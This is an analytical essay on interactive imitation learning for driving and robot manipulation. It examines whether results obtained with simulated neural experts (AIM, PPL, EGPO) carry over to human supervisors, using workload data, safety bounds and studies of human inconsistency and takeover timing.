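In their summary of AIM, Cai and colleagues claim a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost" and learning efficiency. The 40% matches the ratio of the two methods' success rates in MetaDrive (0.82 to 0.58), where they used almost the same amount of expert data. The expert was a neural network, so "human take-over cost" is the number of steps for which that network had to be available. The researchers acknowledge among the paper's limitations that no person took part, yet one caption describes what "the human believes" when the car in front turns suddenly.

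A network uses the same small amount of computation for every step, but a person's effort varies. A minute of steering between cones is harder than a minute of watching a car on an empty road, and both are harder than a minute away from the screen. Researchers can't measure these differences by counting steps, so they have to ask the people who did the work.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Easy-IIL*. Their method gives most of the work of operating a robot arm to an assistant program. A person demonstrates the task once. The assistant then finds the same objects in new camera images and adapts the demonstrated movement to their positions. It supplies most of the remaining demonstrations and corrections, while the person watches and takes over only when the task is about to fail.

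Ten participants tried the method on two simulated tasks, and five of them also tried it on two tasks with a real arm. For comparison, they trained learners with HG-DAgger and two related methods, in random order. The share of actions that the human supplied fell by a factor of nine to ten, while the learners' average success rates stayed within four percentage points of those with the other methods.

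The participants also rated their workload with the Raw TLX, a questionnaire derived from NASA's Task Load Index. The score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 100, for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A lower score means less workload.

| Task | Best of the other methods | Easy-IIL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball into hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
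| Chicken into saucepan (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 | 2.1 |
| Cup onto holder (real arm) | 62.5 | 28.8 | 2.2 |
| Toy duck into cooker (real arm) | 81.7 | 38.3 | 2.1 |

The rated workload fell by a little more than half, although the participants performed only about a tenth as many actions. These ratings are not a physical scale, so half the score need not mean half the effort. But watching probably accounts for much of the remaining workload, because the participants still had to be ready to prevent a failure at any moment.

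The count of expert-involved steps used for AIM includes every step a person watches, so it would show almost no saving for Easy-IIL if the demonstrations were equal in number and similar in length. The other count suggests a ninefold or tenfold reduction, and the people who did the work reported something in between. Researchers can compute both counts exactly with a simulated expert, but they can't use it to measure how much work a person experiences.

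The ratings come from a small group, and Zhang and colleagues' significance level, p < 0.01, cannot apply to each real-arm task individually. With five pairs of ratings, the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.03 even if all five people agree. However, the scores drop in all four tasks, and the drop is large compared with their spread. Human time was scarce in this study too, with a single participant carrying out all the ablations.

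### How many hours a human version would take

The published step counts allow a rough estimate of how much human time the AIM comparison would have required, assuming that a person is present during every training step, MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second, and each ablation takes as many steps as a full AIM run. MiniGrid has no natural speed, but two moves a second seems reasonable for someone who has to look at the maze and decide. Each comparison includes five interactive methods and behaviour cloning.

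| Part of the study | Steps with one seed | Steps with five seeds | Human time with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive comparison | 26,800 | 134,000 | 3.7 hours |
| Two ablations of AIM | 15,400 | 77,000 | 2.1 hours |
| MiniGrid comparison | 23,400 | 117,000 | 16.3 hours |
| Total | 65,600 | 328,000 | 22.1 hours |

The assumed speed for MetaDrive is realistic, since a person supervised a 10,000-step PPL run there in 12 minutes. If people could leave whenever the learner was not using its expert, the total would fall to about nine hours. But they would have to return instantly, which is hard to imagine when they may be called every few seconds.

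One researcher could complete the twenty-two hours in about three working days, but the results would depend on that person's driving and how it changed over those days. If ten participants each completed every part once, the total would be about 44 hours. With five repetitions each, it would be about 220 hours.

These figures leave out recruitment, breaks and practice. In the PPL study, participants practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. The estimate also covers only the runs in the published tables. Researchers change an algorithm many times before settling on a final version, and each change could mean calling human participants back, while a neural expert only requires restarting the program.

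## The inference from a simulated expert to a human one

A neural expert saves researchers many hours of human supervision, but they often want to draw conclusions about people. Suppose one method reaches a success rate of 0.82 with a neural expert and another reaches 0.58. A reader could take this result to support three claims, each requiring more premises than the one before.

| Claim | What it says | What has to be true |
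|---|---|---|
| Learning | The method can learn from a competent, steady expert | The expert acts correctly, and its action depends only on the current state |
| Ranking | The method would also beat its rival with human experts | The simulated expert also steps in when a person would, and sees and controls what a person would, or else the gap between the methods survives the differences |
| Effort | The method would save people a given share of their effort | All of this, and the step counts themselves carry over and measure effort |

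Researchers can check the premises of the learning claim on the network itself, without knowing anything about people. They still have to generalise from that one network to other equally good and steady experts, but this is a fairly modest step.

The ranking of the two methods is meant to apply to human teachers, who took no part in the experiment. If the neural expert matched people in every respect that affects training, the ranking would automatically apply to them too. No neural expert does, so researchers have to assume that the mismatches do not hurt one method much more than the other.

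The effort claim applies to human experts only if the methods' action counts, as well as their ranking, stay the same when a person replaces the network. In MiniGrid, AIM used 400 expert actions and ThriftyDAgger used 2,000, a saving of 80%. Suppose AIM's 400 actions came from 200 calls and ThriftyDAgger's 2,000 from 100 calls, and that a person keeps control for five steps longer than the network on each call. The totals would then be 1,400 and 2,500. AIM would still need fewer actions, but the saving would fall to 44%.

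*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for interactive systems in general. It describes test collections (reusable sets of test data for scoring systems automatically) as standard for comparing systems but weak at measuring their usefulness in practice. It also treats test collections as a simple form of user simulation.

### The expert's mistakes in EGPO's bound

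Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much danger the car meets during EGPO training, while the learner and the expert share control. They assume that in every state the expert's chance of taking an unsafe action is at most some small number, written here as δ. The training risk V is the expected number of unsafe steps in a drive, where a step t steps into the drive counts for γᵗ and γ is 0.99. The bound in Peng and colleagues is

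V ≤ δ/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where η is the threshold of EGPO's takeover rule and K is the area of the largest set of actions that the expert lets through in any state.

The proof adds up three kinds of risk:

- The expert's own driving contributes at most δ per step, which sums to δ/(1 − γ).
- The expert may let an unsafe action through. Its own density at any such action is at least η, so if there were many of them, the expert would often choose one itself. Because it does so with probability at most δ, the unsafe actions it lets through cover an area of at most δ/η.
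- An action may be safe now but leave the car in a worse position, from which even the expert runs a risk of up to δ/(1 − γ).

One step of the proof works only if the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, and a learner that steers precisely can break that condition. If the density can reach m, the 1/η term becomes m/η, but K can be replaced by 1 because the learner's total probability is at most 1. The bound is proportional to δ in both versions.

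With η = 0.05 and both m and K equal to 1, the bracket equals 120. An expert with δ = 0.001 has a risk of at most 0.1 when it drives alone, and the bound for training is 12. Doubling δ to 0.002 doubles these limits to 0.2 and 24. V can't exceed 100 even if every step is unsafe, so the training bound is uninformative once δ passes about 0.008.

Peng and colleagues' own expert averaged 1.26 collisions per drive of at most 1,500 steps, or at least 0.0008 collisions per step. But δ has to hold in every state, not just on average. A car travelling at 36 km/h half a metre from a barrier will hit it within a tenth of a second whatever the driver does, so δ is 1 there. I therefore read the theorem as showing how the expert's mistakes affect training, not as a usable estimate of risk. Peng and colleagues cite the extra collisions with their two weaker experts as support for the theorem. The increase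 is in the direction the theorem implies, but two weaker experts can't show that risk grows in proportion.

### PPL's bound compares the learner with the expert

EGPO's bound covers danger during training and leaves open how well the learner drives afterwards. The bound for PPL is about the trained policy. It uses J, the expected total reward of a policy with later steps discounted, and Cai and colleagues prove that

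J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × (√A + 2D)

U is the largest difference that the choice of a single action can make to the total reward if the expert chooses every later action. D measures how much the states the learner visits differ from those in its preference data. A combines the error left after training with the error in the preference labels, plus a term that depends on the algorithm's settings.

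The label error arises because PPL reuses each correction. When the expert intervenes, PPL predicts where the learner's action would have taken the car over the next few steps and assumes the expert would make the same correction in those states. Predicting further ahead covers more of the dangerous states, which lowers D, but the copied corrections fit less well, which raises A. In MetaDrive, four steps worked best.

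The best possible policy for the task does not appear in this inequality. The learner's full shortfall is

J(best) − J(learner) = [J(best) − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(learner)]

and the theorem limits only the second bracket. A perfect copy of a bad expert has a gap of zero.

PPL's neural expert failed in 17% of test drives and its learner in 20%. If the expert's failure rate doubled to 34% and the gap stayed at three percentage points, the learner would fail in 37% of drives. The bound could even become tighter with a worse expert. If an expert soon crashes whatever the first action is, U is close to zero, and the theorem guarantees that the learner will closely match an expert that drives badly.

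"Near-expert performance" means good performance only if the expert is good, which has to be checked separately. The human experts in the PPL study did better than the network, succeeding in 95% of drives.

### An expert without a memory

Both proofs treat the expert as a probability distribution over actions given the current state. Peng and colleagues say their assumption places no constraint on the structure of the expert's policy, but in their notation the policy still depends only on the current state. A neural expert whose only input is the current observation meets this condition by construction, but a person may not, because they can also act on what they remember from a few seconds ago.

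Suppose a driver brakes at −0.2 in a certain state, but at −0.6 in the same state after a near miss. If half the recordings of that state follow a near miss, a learner trained on squared error will brake at −0.4, which this driver never does. More data will not bring the average squared error below 0.04.

In interactive training, the learner helps create that history. A clumsy learner causes near misses and so receives cautious corrections, then receives more relaxed ones as it improves. The expert's answer in a given state therefore changes during training. PPL's proof also requires that the expert's future reward depend only on the present state and action, which is not true for this driver.

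Adding recent near misses to the state would fix the mathematical problem, but the learner would then have to receive them too. In AIM's MetaDrive experiments, the learner is a small network that receives only the 259 numbers of the current observation. PPL has the same difficulty with takeovers, because it models the decision to intervene as a fixed function of the state and the learner's action. It therefore cannot represent a supervisor who loses trust after several mistakes and starts to step in sooner.

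### Missed and late takeovers

If the expert never acts unsafely (δ = 0), EGPO's bound on training risk is also zero. The takeover rule uses the expert's own action probabilities, so such an expert also never lets the learner take an unsafe action. In people, driving well and noticing someone else's mistake in time are separate abilities.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced EGPO's neural expert with people and changed the theory to match. Their method is called HACO, and its bound has a separate error rate, κ, for failing to intervene when the learner acts unsafely. The steps of their proof give

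V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × (δ + κ + γδK/(1 − γ))

although the published theorem has δ² in place of δ in the last term. With δ = 0 and κ = 0.01, the limit is 1 instead of 0. Doubling δ no longer doubles the whole bound, because κ stays where it was.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method with human supervisors, also assumes that κ is small in every state. This is a strong assumption about attention because it must hold throughout a session, including the last minute.

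People can also intervene too late. Li and colleagues found that people usually take over some time after a faulty action, so a learner that has already begun to correct itself may be penalised for the correction. When they asked their human supervisors to step in less often and keep control for longer, the learner's success rate was 0.40, compared with 0.83 under the usual approach. The lower figure may come from a single run, but it suggests that a method's result can depend heavily on takeover habits even when the teacher is human.

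### What the expert sees and controls

When a neural expert receives the same inputs as the learner, its average action depends only on those inputs, so a large enough learner could in principle reproduce it. A person watching the road on a screen, however, might brake for a queue 80 metres ahead when the learner's simulated laser scanner has a range of only 50 metres. The learner would then have no input from which to predict the braking. A simulated experiment may therefore make imitation look easier than it would be with a human expert.

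The controls also differ. A network sets steering and acceleration to exact values at every step, whereas the people in the PPL study used a gamepad or keyboard. For the simulated robot arm, the network sets all six or seven numbers in an action at once. A person with the same goal but using a keyboard would probably make different corrections.

### Does the ranking survive?

Even if all these premises fail to some extent, the ranking claim can still be true. AIM's success rate in MetaDrive was 0.24 higher than ThriftyDAgger's. Its lead would disappear only if switching to human experts lowered AIM's success rate by at least 0.24 more than it lowered ThriftyDAgger's. HG-DAgger and PVP scored 0.61 and 0.62 in the same comparison, a gap so small that their order is almost no evidence of how they would rank with human experts.

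The losses would probably be unequal. Inconsistent human actions would impair the policy under both methods, but they would affect AIM's requests for help more directly, because AIM learns when to ask by comparing the learner's actions with the expert's.

Research on simulated users suggests that the most realistic simulator may not produce the most accurate rankings. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 real sessions to test six programs that imitate people working with AI assistants on websites, games and other projects. The program that came closest to a reference ranking of the assistants was not the one that behaved most like real users. Chat users differ greatly from driving instructors, but the finding is a reason to test rankings directly instead of inferring their accuracy from how lifelike the expert seems.

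### AIM's action-difference test

A simulated expert can also share an assumption with the method under test. In the AIM experiments, the same squared-difference test triggers the neural expert's takeovers in the opening drives, labels the examples from which AIM learns when to ask for help, and defines the deviation ratio.

Cai and colleagues write that AIM "recovers the underlying intervention mechanism that aligns with human intentions". But they programmed the expert to intervene for the same reason assumed in AIM's labels. If the learned score agrees with the expert's takeovers, this shows that AIM can learn a rule it was built to expect, but gives no evidence that people use that rule. The researchers justify their choice on theoretical grounds, citing earlier work showing that a learner can recover the expert's policy if the expert intervenes by this test with a small enough ε.

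This problem affects the success rate less, because a drive succeeds if it reaches the destination, however large the action differences are. AIM's higher success rate is good evidence that its requests help a learner copy this expert.

A person's timing would also affect part of AIM's design. If a supervisor tolerated odd steering on an empty road and took over only near obstacles, most recordings from the opening drives would come from near obstacles, and AIM's score would initially be based on those. After that, however, AIM determines when to call the supervisor, and every new recording comes from one of those calls.

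A fairly easy check would be to run the opening drives with PPL's crash-prediction rule and leave AIM's labels as they are. If AIM kept its lead, the result would not depend on the match between rule and label. A stronger check would be to record people's takeovers and see whether AIM's score predicts them. The PPL experiments used the crash-prediction rule, but AIM was not among the eight methods compared with PPL.

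PPL has a similar overlap, because its neural expert uses a predicted path to determine when to take over, and the method uses the same kind of prediction to determine where to copy corrections. The human participants saw the predicted path on screen, and the researchers told them to intervene only if it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, so the timing of their interventions was not independent of the method either. The display is part of PPL and anyone using the method would see it, which makes this less of a problem.

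Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to favour one assistant by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This bias changed the assistants' scores and ranks, yet none of the four existing sets of quality checks the researchers examined detected it. AIM's expert did not favour AIM in this way, and every method had the same opening drives. However, only AIM learned from labels that matched the expert's rule.

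### The case for a limited claim

One could reply that any controlled experiment simplifies, and that testing a mechanism under known conditions is legitimate as long as the claims are limited to those conditions. Bignold and colleagues, for example, compared a learner that receives advice about single states with one that receives general rules. They programmed two simulated advisers to supply the same information in the same amount, so any difference in learning comes from the form of the advice. No two people could be matched so exactly. They acknowledge that real users do not have a ready-made set of rules, as their simulated adviser does, and they call such tests "indicative evaluations".

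The same defence works for AIM. When researchers know the expert's rule, they can check whether the method learns it, which they couldn't do if the supervisor's reasons were unknown. A method that failed this test would be a poor candidate for a study with people. I find this defence convincing for the learning claim and for rankings among methods that all learn from a neural expert. It does not cover claims about human effort or human intentions, because the experiment held fixed the things that would have to vary to support them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* calls for more studies of which features separate human feedback from that of simulated teachers, and without that knowledge it is hard to say how far even a limited claim generalizes.

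### The limitations the researchers state

In the AIM paper, Cai and colleagues say they assume an expert who knows the optimal control strategy and behaves correctly. They ran no experiments or user studies with real people, whose demonstrations may be imperfect or faulty, and say they have not explored people supervising several learners at once. In the PPL paper, they assume that the expert always knows the best corrective action and demonstrates it accurately, whereas people can be inconsistent or choose a worse action. They also note that all their experiments took place in simulation, so PPL's safety and effectiveness on physical robots remain open questions.

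These statements cover the correctness of the expert's actions, and the PPL paper also mentions consistency. They omit the timing of takeovers and the difference between what a person and a network can observe.

The neural experts do not meet the stated assumption either, since even the best of them failed about one time in six. Both methods have therefore already worked with an imperfect teacher, but every run of a given experiment used the same one. Five human supervisors with the same average success rate could have different weaknesses, and a learner that could handle the network's mistakes might not handle theirs.

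## How human teachers differ from a trained policy

Studies of people who supervise robots and cars show how much human teachers can differ from the correct, consistent expert that Cai and colleagues assume. The table lists seven differences. A neural expert can also have the first two, but researchers can measure its faults and reproduce them exactly.

| Departure | What it means | In a typical neural expert |
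|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The action is worse for the task than another the expert could have taken | Present |
| Inconsistency | One person acts differently in what looks like the same state | Present if the network draws its actions at random, with a known spread |
| Different strategies | Several people do the same task in different ways that all work | Absent when one network teaches every run |
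| Dependence on the past | The action or takeover depends on more than the current state | Absent from the actions if the network receives only the current observation |
| Late or missed takeovers | The expert steps in some time after the error, or not at all | Absent unless the programmer adds a delay |
| Feedback that follows progress | The expert judges the same action differently as the learner improves | Absent with a fixed threshold |
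| Preference | The expert corrects behaviour that is safe but not to their taste | Limited to what the reward favours |

### Mistakes

If a person's steering errors scatter evenly around the correct value, a learner trained on squared error can average them out. With a typical error of 0.2 per label, the mean of 25 independent labels is typically off by 0.04. Errors in one direction don't cancel, so someone who always brakes late teaches the learner to brake late, however many laps they drive.

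Teegavarapu and colleagues measured human errors in their pilot study. They used their trained estimate of each action's value to calculate how many steps the robot would still need after a given action, then divided this by the number it would need after the best action. A score of 1 is therefore perfect, and higher scores are worse. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections made while the robot was learning averaged 3.16.

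This ratio magnifies errors near the goal. A wrong move that adds four steps scores 3 if the goal was two steps away, but 1.08 if it was 50 steps away. A network also estimates the step counts, and its estimates may be poor for movements that were rare in its training data. By a second measure, which covers whole interventions, 30.1% of interventions left the robot further from the goal than when the person took over. Most human actions still had a higher estimated value than the robot's own (51.8% to 69.9%, depending on the participant), but HG-DAgger would copy the others too.

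A human teacher's confidence may be a poor guide to the quality of their corrections. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same four recorded missions and could intervene once in each by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnels the robot explored. Novices' interventions did not significantly change the area explored compared with no intervention, and some novices made things worse. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above people with intermediate experience (4.2). Only 19 participants gave ratings, but the results are a reason not to weight corrections by the teacher's confidence.

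### Inconsistency within one person

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) decided against ordinary interactive imitation learning because it needs consistent interventions, which they say one cannot expect from average drivers. They base this on earlier recordings of everyday driving, in which drivers regularly intervened at a few curves but not at similar ones. Their own study does not measure consistency.

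A human driver may have a good reason to slow at one curve but not at another of the same shape, such as a concealed driveway beside the first. But a learner that receives only the car's speed and the shape of the road gets two different answers to the same input, and learns to slow a little at every curve.

The driving function in the study controls only the car's speed, which it plans from speed limits and curves. Schwager and colleagues had it store what it learned by location, so that a correction at one curve would not affect the others. They also expected drivers to react late and too strongly. Their algorithm allows for late reactions by extending each pedal intervention backwards in time by half its length, up to three seconds. It allows for overreaction by averaging the driver's speed with the planned speed. If the plan was 60 km/h and the driver did 80, the next plan is about 70,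 and the driver can correct it again on the next drive.

In a driving simulator, 43 people used first an ordinary version of the system and then one that learned from their interventions. The share of driving time in which they pressed a pedal fell from 22.3% to 12.0%, though some of that drop may come from practice. The learning version also stored accidental interventions, which the drivers affected found difficult and irritating to undo. Programmed experts do not press a pedal by accident, so an algorithm tested only with them may have no way to handle such mistakes.

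### Different strategies between people

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the demonstrations pass it on the left, with a steering value of −1, and half pass it on the right, with +1. If the learner steers a, its average squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The mean squared error is smallest at a = 0, where it is 1, compared with 2 for either of the safe answers, so the learner drives straight into the obstacle. Every demonstration was correct, and adding more in the same proportion would not change this result. Such data are multimodal, meaning they contain clearly different actions for the same state.

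Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, show how much this can matter with real demonstrators. They trained a base policy on one proficient operator's recordings, then added recordings from a single operator and retrained. In the three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a square nut on a peg, a round nut on a peg, or a hammer in a drawer.

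| Task | Base policy's success (%) | After adding the most helpful operator (%) | After adding the least helpful operator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 38.7 | 54.3 | 27.3 |
| Round nut | 13.3 | 26.7 | 7.3 |
| Hammer | 24.7 | 38.0 | 4.0 |

In the hammer task, adding five demonstrations from one person to 25 good ones ruined the policy. For both nuts, the most helpful operator was the person who had made the base recordings. Skill probably explains part of the pattern. The two operators who lowered the success rate for the square nut came from the "okay" rather than the "better" group in robomimic, the public collection that supplied those recordings.

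A user study by Gandhi and colleagues separates style from skill somewhat better. They randomly assigned 16 people to demonstrate the round-nut task either freely or with guidance. The guided group first watched examples of the base operator's style. While they demonstrated, a light turned red whenever their action differed too much from the base policy's in a familiar state. Policies trained with the free demonstrations succeeded 9.6% of the time, below the base policy's 13.3%, while those trained with the guided demonstrations succeeded 15.7% of the time. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants.

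The effect was larger when four people moved a real robot arm by hand to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base operator tilted the pan forwards, but some participants tilted it sideways, and one resulting policy moved sideways, then forwards, and failed. The success rate was 60% for the base policy, 30% after free demonstrations and 85% after guided ones. Here the same people gave the free demonstrations first and then the guided ones, so practice may explain some of the recovery.

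Gandhi and colleagues tried a network with two output components, one for each operator in the data, which could represent more than one answer, such as passing the obstacle on either side. With the least helpful operator's recordings, it still succeeded only 4.7% of the time with the round nut and 6.7% with the hammer.

In interactive training, the teacher's strategy can also conflict with the learner's. A supervisor sees what the robot does but not what it would do next, and may steer it towards an object's left side when it has learned to grasp from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their final policies preferred different actions from the human ones in the same states, although people and policies had similar success rates of about 70–80%. They attribute this mainly to different strategies, but the human actions also had lower estimated values, so some of the difference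 could be error.

### Pauses and dependence on the past

A person about to push a peg into a hole might wait in 80% of the recorded steps for that state and move in the other 20%. A learner that copies the most frequent action will wait. Because waiting leaves the state unchanged, the learner will never move, even though its action matches the person's in 80% of those steps.

A learner that draws its action at random in the same proportions does better. It moves at the fifth step on average, though it has a 1.2% chance of not having moved after 20 steps. A person who always waited exactly four steps, to let the arm stop shaking, would be a non-Markovian expert. Neither learner can reproduce that wait from the current state alone, because the right action depends on how long the arm has already been still.

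*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes robot policies that barely moved for long periods at the difficult parts of a task, where the expert had also paused or made very small movements. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human experts "inevitably non-Markovian" because they draw on earlier observations and actions even when they try not to.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained a network on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The network predicted the next 20 actions from one observation, and they compared its accuracy at different delays between observation and action. It predicted a person's action best from the camera observation recorded ten steps earlier, and every delay below 18 steps gave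 better predictions than the current observation. If people acted only on the present state, an older observation could not contain more information about their action than the current one. A trained network's accuracy measures this information only indirectly, but the result is consistent with people acting on what they saw a moment earlier.

Most current robot policies predict a block of actions at once, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of doing so to human delay. AIM's learner in MetaDrive predicts a single action from the current observation, which suits its neural expert but might suit a person less well.

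The decision to take over can also depend on the past. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the robot's action just before a takeover was, on average, about as good as its actions at other times, but people tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. Participants were told to intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged this pattern. If this pattern is typical, a method that penalises the last action before a takeover will often penalise an ordinary one. AIM's squared-difference rule would miss a stalled robot whose individual actions all look reasonable.

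### Late reactions and lapses of attention

Human feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, according to earlier research cited in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017). At ten steps a second, that is a delay of two to eight steps, during which the car travels two to eight metres at 36 km/h.

HG-DAgger starts recording the expert only after this delay, so the learner gets examples of recovering from a bad position but not of avoiding it. A method that treats every step without an intervention as approved will also label the original error as good driving. Zhu and colleagues' human supervisors sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

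Correcting for the delay in human feedback is harder than shifting every label by a fixed amount. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a small change in the assumed delay greatly changed performance, and reports that less avid users need longer to decide on feedback.

Human teachers sometimes delay intervening on purpose. In the tunnel study, novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because the robot sometimes solved such problems alone. The statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four decisions as independent, which makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. Still, operators may take over late out of patience or inattention, and timing alone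 is not enough to distinguish the two.

People are also poor at noticing failures that look like normal operation. In one of the four tunnel missions, the robot did not get stuck, but at a junction near the end it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it had not. Only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the others had stopped paying attention or didn't know what to look for.

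Human-factors researchers call people "out of the loop" when they have watched automation for a long time and lost track of the situation. They may grab the wheel quickly but not know what to do. VDA's *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, a research report from the German car industry, suggests that attention matters more than hand position. Drivers allowed to take their hands off the wheel took no longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits. According to the report, monitoring drivers' glances can keep them involved enough to make up for the disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel.

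Imitation-learning studies are a weak test of vigilance because their sessions are short. The human-supervised PPL run took 12 minutes, and Schwager and colleagues kept their sessions to an hour partly so that participants could concentrate. A supervisor in the third hour of an uneventful shift may perform much worse.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

Teachers often give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired or because they praise a good action less once it has become routine. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

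Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. A "bad" dog walked across them, an "alright" dog took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and +50, for generous praise. Each participant watched three attempts. The dog's behaviour in the first two varied between groups, but in the third it was always "alright". The table gives the feedback for the first step of the third attempt, which was the same in every group.

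| First two attempts | Third attempt | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because all three groups had given feedback for the same number of attempts. A learner that treats the slider as a fixed reward would receive contradictory scores for the same action.

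MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after action a in state s, and V(s) is the total to expect from the learner's usual behaviour there. An action that improves on the learner's habits has a positive advantage, and the same action has a negative one once the learner normally does better. This fits the first and last groups. For the middle group the advantage should be about zero, since the dog did what it always did, but those participants clearly punished it. They may have been comparing the dog with the shortest route they wanted as well as with its own past.

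The result does not carry over directly to HG-DAgger or AIM, because a score on a slider is not a corrective action. A supervisor could steer the same way throughout and still become more tolerant or stricter about when to take over. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience taught a robot arm to hang mugs over three rounds of 25 attempts each. In the first round, they controlled the arm for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. By the third round, the cumulative shares had fallen to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%.

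The shares probably fell because the learner improved, but the teachers could also have changed. Researchers who use a neural expert with a fixed threshold can rule out such a change. Effort counts can also depend on the operator. In the first round, one operator intervened more than twice as much as the other two on the same task.

### Preference that is not error

A driver may take over from a system that is working well. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), based on a study on German roads, treats personal preference as a separate reason for intervening. Schwager and colleagues report that it was the most common reason, mostly when no other traffic was involved.

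One driver from those recordings pressed the accelerator four times in a row while the car slowed for two successive speed limits. The driver said afterwards that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. The presses showed that the driver was dissatisfied but didn't demonstrate how they wanted the car to drive, and copying them would have produced a series of small surges instead of a smoother slowdown.

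Preferences also cause problems when a learner combines several people's data. If one driver wants to take a bend at 70 km/h and another at 90, a shared policy trained on squared error learns to take it at 80, which may annoy both. A success rate would not reveal the problem because nobody crashes. A method that treats each takeover as a sign of danger would also learn to request help at a safe bend.

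The remedy for clashing strategies can make this worse. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to pour cereal before milk. Their guidance would push every later teacher towards cereal first, including those who prefer milk first. Their approach suits tasks where people don't mind how the robot does them.

Schwager and colleagues fitted the speed profile to each driver, and 40 of the 43 drivers rated the adapted profile higher than the original. But a person's own driving may not be the right thing to imitate. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers preferred an automated style like their own and two in which drivers wanted a more cautious one.

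### What people do better

Human teachers are sometimes more capable than the available neural expert, as they were in the PPL study. Gao and colleagues report that human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. A neural expert trained by those methods would not be a useful teacher for such tasks.

Experience improved the help people gave in the tunnels. Experienced operators directed the robot away from places where it would fail, and in three of the four missions the robot explored the most after their interventions. Novices and intermediates sometimes sent it into a narrow passage because they had not recognised the difficulty. However, there were only five experienced operators. In the mission with the wrong turn at the junction, the robot did better alone than with human help.

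People also teach with the future in mind. The interactive-learning survey describes a study in which some users gave feedback to guide the learner's next action rather than judge its last one. Such feedback could warn a learner before it makes an error, but most algorithms apply feedback to past actions, so they would reward or punish the wrong one. PPL's simulated expert also checks for future problems, but only those its programmers specified.

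People can also explain their actions. A takeover looks the same in the recording whether the supervisor saw a hazard, disliked the robot's style or ran out of patience. Asking the supervisor afterwards can separate these cases, although people's confidence in their own judgement is not always a good guide. After one tunnel mission, an experienced operator who had stepped in to save time said that the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route by itself. A learner with only the recording would have treated that intervention as correcting a mistake.

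## Experiments that used both simulated and human experts

The most direct way to test whether results from a neural expert also hold for people is to train the same methods with both. Cai and colleagues did this in the PPL paper, where nine methods learned to drive in MetaDrive from human experts and, separately, from a neural one. Studies of recorded demonstrations also compare human and simulated experts, and their results differ on how much the type of expert matters.

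### How PPL reuses a correction

PPL copies each correction to the next few states on the learner's predicted path. At every step of an intervention, it records the expert's action, a⁺, and the action the learner would have taken, a⁻. It then stores a preference for a⁺ over a⁻ in the current state and in each of the next L states predicted under a⁻.

With L = 4, the value for MetaDrive, each corrected step gives five preferences, so 1,800 corrected steps give 9,000. Training then minimises the sum of two losses. The behaviour-cloning loss is the average of −log π(a⁺|s) over the recorded corrections, where π(a|s) is the probability density the learner's policy gives to action a in state s. The preference loss is the average of

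−log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s))

over the stored preferences, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β = 0.1. It is 0.69 when the policy gives both actions the same density, and falls to 0.49 when a⁺ has 100 times the density of a⁻. Training therefore moves the policy away from the rejected action as well as towards the expert's.

Cai and colleagues also tried three other preference losses, but only with the neural expert. DPO did about as well as the loss above (0.80 against 0.81), while IPO and SLiC-HF reached only 0.35 and 0.32. Nobody has checked whether the same loss would work best with human corrections.

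### Nine methods with two kinds of teacher

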